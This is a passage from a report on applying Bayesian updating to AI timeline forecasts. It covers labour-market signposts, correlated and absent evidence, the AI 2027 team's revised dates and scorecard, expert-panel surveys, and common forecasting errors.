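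The lack of large effects so far on total employment, productivity and growth should barely change the view of someone with 20% confidence in the transformative view. Suppose, for illustration, that this lack of effects had a 95% chance under the transformative view and a 99% chance under the normal-technology view. That person's confidence would then fall to about 19%.

One of the two thresholds for national data in the earlier list of signposts was a 3-point fall in two years in the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54, while output grows. Goldman Sachs' forecast would not meet it, since it implies that unemployment would rise by less than 2 points over that time. A more drastic model by Wang and Wong (2026), in the Richmond Fed working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, would meet it. They calculate that AI could eventually triple productivity and eliminate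 23% of employment, half of it within five years. If that half were spread evenly over the five years, the employment rate for this age group would fall by nearly 2 points a year from today's level of about 80%.

The other concerned labour productivity. The table adds a third threshold and shows when each could be met if the change began in January 2028:

| Threshold | Earliest news | Possible false alarm |
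|---|---|---|
| Employment rate at ages 25 to 54 falls 3 points in two years while output grows | Second half of 2029, at Wang and Wong's average pace | A recovery in which firms delay hiring, as after the 2001 recession |
| Labour productivity grows more than 5% a year for two years | February 2030, followed by revisions | A recession that removes mainly low-paid jobs, then a rebound |
| Capital's share of income stays above the 95% range of its pre-2020 trend, extended forward, for a year (proposed here) | Early 2029 | Higher profits from weaker competition |

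A forecaster can guard against false alarms by requiring effects in at least two of total employment, productivity and growth, and by checking whether job losses are largest in occupations exposed to AI.

Suppose that meeting two of these thresholds by the end of 2030 has a 40% chance under the transformative view and a 2% chance under the normal-technology view. The first figure is not higher because supporters of the transformative view often expect the break to come later. If confidence in that view started at 20%, meeting the thresholds would raise it to 83%, while missing them would lower it only to 13%. A ministry that waited for such strong evidence before preparing would probably not learn that it needed a plan until about two years after people had started losing their jobs.

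## Combining the signs into a revised forecast

A forecaster can combine several signposts by multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio for each one. The ratios in the following example are invented.

Suppose the forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 3 on the transformative view, or 25% confidence. By the end of 2028, an AI system does well on paid projects and also meets the conditions for reliability and cost. That result is four times as likely under the transformative view, so the odds rise to 4 to 3, or 57%. Employment at ages 35 to 49 in highly exposed occupations then falls 5% relative to other occupations. This misses the 10% threshold proposed earlier, so it is weaker evidence, only 1.5 times as likely under the transformative view. The odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. A confirmed plateau is one-fifth as likely under the transformative view. If the forecaster had seen that instead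 of these two results, the starting odds would have fallen to 1 to 15, or about 6%.

The starting point matters as much as the evidence:

| Starting confidence | After paid projects | After job losses too | After a plateau instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 24% | 1% |
| 25% | 57% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 86% | 17% |

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor in every row. A sceptic may still think the transformative view unlikely after two signs in its favour, yet agree with everyone else about how strongly those signs support it.

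### When two signs share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, under each view, knowing about one sign would not help predict the other. That is doubtful here, because under either view some experienced workers would lose their jobs if AI did paid projects cheaply and reliably.

Suppose job losses of this size have a 30% chance under the transformative view and a 20% chance under the normal-technology view, which gives the ratio of 1.5. Once AI has passed the test on paid projects, those chances might be 45% and 40%. The ratio for job losses is then only 1.125, and confidence in the transformative view ends at 60% instead of 67%.

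The correction is larger when two tests measure nearly the same thing. If a second test of paid work also had a ratio of 4, multiplying by it would raise the forecaster's confidence from 57% to 84%. But a system that passed the first test would probably pass the second, with, say, a 90% chance under the transformative view and a 75% chance under the other. The second ratio is then 1.2, and confidence rises only to 62%.

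In July 2026, Wiblin gave five reasons to expect AGI sooner than he had in January:

- Useful AI agents arrived about a year before he expected.
- AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had predicted.
- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research.
- Claude Mythos Preview put capabilities about three months ahead of schedule.
- Long chains of reasoning turned out to cost less than he had thought.

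Wiblin's one reason to expect it later was that AI was still bad at messy real-world work. Overall, he moved his dates about a year earlier. The first three reasons are largely effects of the same improvement in coding agents, so anyone who treated them as three separate signs would move their dates too far. Wiblin may have allowed for this, since he made a single overall judgement.

### What a missing sign is worth

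A sign that has not appeared is evidence only if it should have appeared by now. The likelihood ratio for its absence is

(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)

where p₁ is the chance that it would already be visible under the transformative view, and p₂ is the same chance under the normal-technology view.

In an earlier example, the chance that job losses would spread to experienced workers by the end of 2030 was 50% under the transformative view and 10% under the normal-technology view. If they haven't spread by then, confidence in the transformative view falls from 25% to 16%. The chances of a spread by the end of 2026 might be only 5% and 1%, so its absence at that point would lower confidence only to 24%.

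Jobs can outlast the need for them, so a lack of job losses is weak evidence at first. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) cites the forecaster Patrick Molgaard, who points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although their task was effectively obsolete. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expect a similar delay. Their median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that total US employment will be up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. (One of them, Ľuboš Saloky, expects a fall of roughly 11% by 2035 once he counts people who give up looking for work.)

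If nobody has looked for a sign, its absence has a ratio of 1. For example, the lack of Remote Labor Index scores since July 2026 is no evidence that progress has stopped. A missing result is stronger evidence when a company has run the test and usually publishes its good results, because the result was then probably disappointing.

### How the *AI 2027* team changed its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have kept unusually full records of their forecasts. The medians below are for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All but the last row come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

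| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Evidence they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: an early forecasting model, and high scores on a test of AI research |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: later versions of the model |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a talk with another forecaster. Lifland: corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down |
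| November 2025 to January 2026 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were slower than the scenario. Lifland: a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Both: faster growth in time horizons, and more useful coding agents |

These changes are small beside earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland also brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Several of their reasons came from a single source, METR's time horizons. They switched to METR's larger set of tasks, added three new models, and cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

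Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. It resembles moving a threshold after seeing a result, though he disclosed it.

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, added two more ways to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If current uplift is 1.5, the date moves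 five months later. The doubling time matters more. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, "independently" gave basically the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and they all feed into the same model of computing power and research. The team says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached the same date.

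In August the team also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. It had not been consistent about this before. Anyone using the forecasts to estimate when something will actually happen therefore needs to allow separately for pauses and regulation. By 24 November the AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update.

### Grading *AI 2027* against events

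Because the scenario's predictions are dated, the AI Futures Project could compare its pace with reality. In February 2026 it estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, an event due 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. The run from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

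The 65% depends on how the predictions are grouped. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, which would get nearly half the weight. The team therefore averaged within each category first. This is sensible because predictions about the same thing should not count as independent evidence.

The results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The leading American company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals, whereas the scenario had predicted three to nine. AI's uplift to research was also behind schedule, mostly because the team concluded from METR's trial that the initial uplift had been lower than they had assumed.

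By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the team had dropped its old predictions in between, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been especially slow. Some of the improvement may come from the shorter list. The biggest miss was the prediction about how important the public would consider AI. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign that it had.

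Even a perfect grade so far would be weak evidence for the transformative view, because most of the events the scenario describes before 2027 could also happen under the normal-technology view. The AI Futures Project doubted that anyone could tell with much confidence, from evidence up to the end of 2026, whether AI would start to accelerate its own development in 2027. Slow progress could also make the team less certain about dates because, as it explained in a reply to a reader, later forecasts spread the possible dates over more years.

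### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts since June 2025, along with superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in past forecasting competitions. The panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

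The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030. The share was 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the survey described earlier. It will reach 18% in early 2030 if it keeps growing by about a third a year, but only about 13% by the end of 2030 if it keeps adding about 1.5 percentage points a year. The experts' forecast may also be too low, because their survey gave them an older estimate of 2% as the starting point.

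A median forecast leaves out most of the disagreement and uncertainty among experts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said above 81% and another quarter said below 30%.

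The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has changed its mind less than the *AI 2027* team. On one question repeated from the first survey, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their original answer, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050.

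Experts have underestimated AI's progress on some mathematics tests. In the survey by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by 2030, but Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of the gold-level result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

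Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Respondents to a separate survey about 2025, discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. However, they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure, as the AI Futures Project noted when grading its own scenario.

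### Why the same data moved people differently

Some forecasters disagree about dates because they define AGI differently. The expert panel's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that such a system exists. In July 2026 the median date on Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition includes robotics but not long projects or original scientific ideas. A system that beat every expert at cognitive work but controlled robots poorly would meet the *AI 2027* team's definition but not Metaculus's. Metaculus's forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, so their median may not represent informed opinion in general.

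Prior expectations explain other differences. Time horizons doubled every four months in 2026, about as fast as Wiblin had expected, so this pace didn't change his dates. *AI 2027* had assumed a doubling every 5.5 months, so the same data moved its forecast dates earlier.

Forecasters also differ in how much they trust benchmarks and models. In January 2026, Lifland put his date for an automated coder about a year and a half later than his own model did, partly to allow for mistakes nobody had found. Wiblin gives a lot of weight to messy work that benchmarks miss, such as running a café in Stockholm, where the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months under an AI manager. He says nobody yet knows whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, so forecasters can weight the two differently and still defend their dates.

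### Should benchmark surprises move economic forecasts?

Sceptics say that a surprisingly high test score is a reason to change a forecast about test scores, but not a forecast about the economy. Their case has some support from people who expect AI to improve a lot. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial AI advances by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, against typical official and private forecasts of about 2%. The economists' modest growth forecasts did not depend on AI remaining weak, since the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

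How much a surprising benchmark result should change an economic forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thinks very capable AI is to break economic trends. Suppose the result raises the chance of such AI by 2030 from 50% to 80% (invented numbers). If such AI would have a 10% chance of breaking economic trends, the chance of a break rises from 5% to 8%. If it would have a 60% chance, the chance of a break rises from 30% to 48%. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about slow adoption are reasons to choose the lower figure, and a benchmark score is weak evidence against them.

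Defenders of the transformative view reply that forecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful. They can add that the surprises matter most when they concern AI research, because faster research could change the economy even if most firms haven't adopted today's AI. This is a good reason to pay attention to some benchmark surprises, but not to treat them all alike. Repeated success at choosing and running research projects should change a growth forecast much more than a surprise in olympiad mathematics, which should barely change it.

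### Common errors

One result from a new model can appear within a week as a company announcement, a leaderboard record and a dozen news stories. A forecaster can avoid counting it several times by grouping signs that share a cause and giving each group a single ratio.

Updating on every model release can push a forecast too far. Models set 15 records on Epoch AI's index from September 2024 to November 2026. Someone who gave each record a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 in favour of the transformative view would have gone from 25% confidence in that view to 58%, even though both views allow for regular records. It is better to update on fixed dates, such as every three months, and to count quiet periods as evidence too. Small changes may also be noise in the forecaster's own judgement. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland,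 then checked his own numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones.

People can also overreact to a single failed forecast. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has already disproved a forecast, made with 80% confidence, about its ability to play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old. Well-calibrated 80% forecasts should fail one time in five, so this failure alone is little reason to distrust the forecaster.

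**Moving thresholds.** *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Lifland and colleagues complain that several newspapers compared the year the team had once considered most likely, 2027, with a later median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so the comparison exaggerates any delay. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. Some of the newspapers also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that the team's website had calculated from Lifland's estimates.
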